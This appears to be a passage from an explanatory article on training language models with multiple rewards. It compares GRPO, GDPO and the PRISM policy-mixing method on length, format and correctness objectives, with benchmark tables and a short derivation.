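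In mathematics, they gave one reward for correct answers and another for responses of at most 4,000 tokens. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps under both methods, while correctness dipped. Correctness later recovered, more fully with GDPO. On a 7-billion-parameter model, reducing the length reward's weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often responses exceeded the limit. They then gave the length reward only when the answer was also correct. The table gives the larger model's results on AIME, a set of difficult competition problems.

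| Length reward | Method | Accuracy | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| For any short response | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| For any short response | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| For short, correct responses | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| For short, correct responses | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The gate improved accuracy with both methods, but only GDPO with the gate beat the untrained model. The gate lowers the total for a short wrong answer from 1 to 0, while a long correct answer still scores 1. With the gate, more responses exceeded the limit, though still far fewer than before training. On some easier benchmarks, the gate made little difference or slightly reduced accuracy under GRPO.

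### A separate policy for each criterion

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRISM, which trains a separate "positive" policy for each reward instead of combining the rewards before training. It also trains one "negative" policy to produce responses that fail on any criterion. All the policies share one language model, and a short learned prefix selects which policy it follows. To choose each token, PRISM adds the positive policies' logits (the raw scores that determine token probabilities) using adjustable weights, then subtracts a small multiple of the negative policy's logits.

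Without the negative policy, this is closer to a weighted sum than it may seem. Each positive policy ideally multiplies a response's base probability by exp(ηrᵢ). If the weights αᵢ add up to one, multiplying the policies' probabilities, each raised to the power αᵢ, gives

π₀(y|x) · exp(η(α₁r₁ + … + αₙrₙ)),

rescaled to add up to one. This is the optimal policy for a weighted sum of the rewards. Any conjunction has to come from the negative policy, whose training signal is a constant minus the geometric mean of the sigmoids of the criteria's advantages. A low advantage on any criterion makes this signal larger.

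The researchers compared PRISM with GDPO and with GRPO applied to either the sum or the product of the rewards. In one experiment, they trained models on science questions with rewards for accuracy and format. The table shows the percentage of test answers that met the goal of being both correct and in the right format.

| Model and test | Sum | Product | GDPO | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, ScienceQA | 54.0 | 55.4 | 58.0 | 68.5 |
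| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, GPQA | 6.3 | 9.6 | 8.7 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ScienceQA | 76.3 | 74.3 | 76.3 | 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GPQA | 21.2 | 11.2 | 21.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ScienceQA | 83.6 | 84.0 | 82.8 | 84.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GPQA | 27.5 | 24.1 | 26.8 | 28.6 |

PRISM did best in every row, but its lead was small in half of them. Its largest gains were mainly in format. On GPQA, for example, PRISM raised the share of DeepSeek-R1-1.5B's answers with the right format to 81%, compared with 26% for GDPO, but accuracy was only 33% compared with 28%. PRISM also needs more computation, because it evaluates every token under each positive policy and the negative policy. Removing the negative policy lowered one measure of accuracy on a tool-use benchmark from 36.2% to 34.8%, so the conjunctive part helped a little there.

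The product beat the sum in only three of the six rows. Its worst result, on GPQA with Qwen2.5-1.5B, occurred because the model failed to generalize. It used the right format for 98% of ScienceQA answers but only 38% of GPQA answers. On the tool-use benchmark, the product beat the sum on format, 88% to 64%, and on the same measure of accuracy, 33.7% to 27.8%. On helpfulness and harmlessness, the two rules' average scores differed by at most 0.01 on all three test sets.

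Liang and colleagues also varied the number of rewards in the tool-use task, starting with correctness alone, then adding format and then length. As they added rewards, correctness clearly fell with both the product and GDPO. It stayed fairly stable with the sum, which made less progress on format and length, and barely changed with PRISM.
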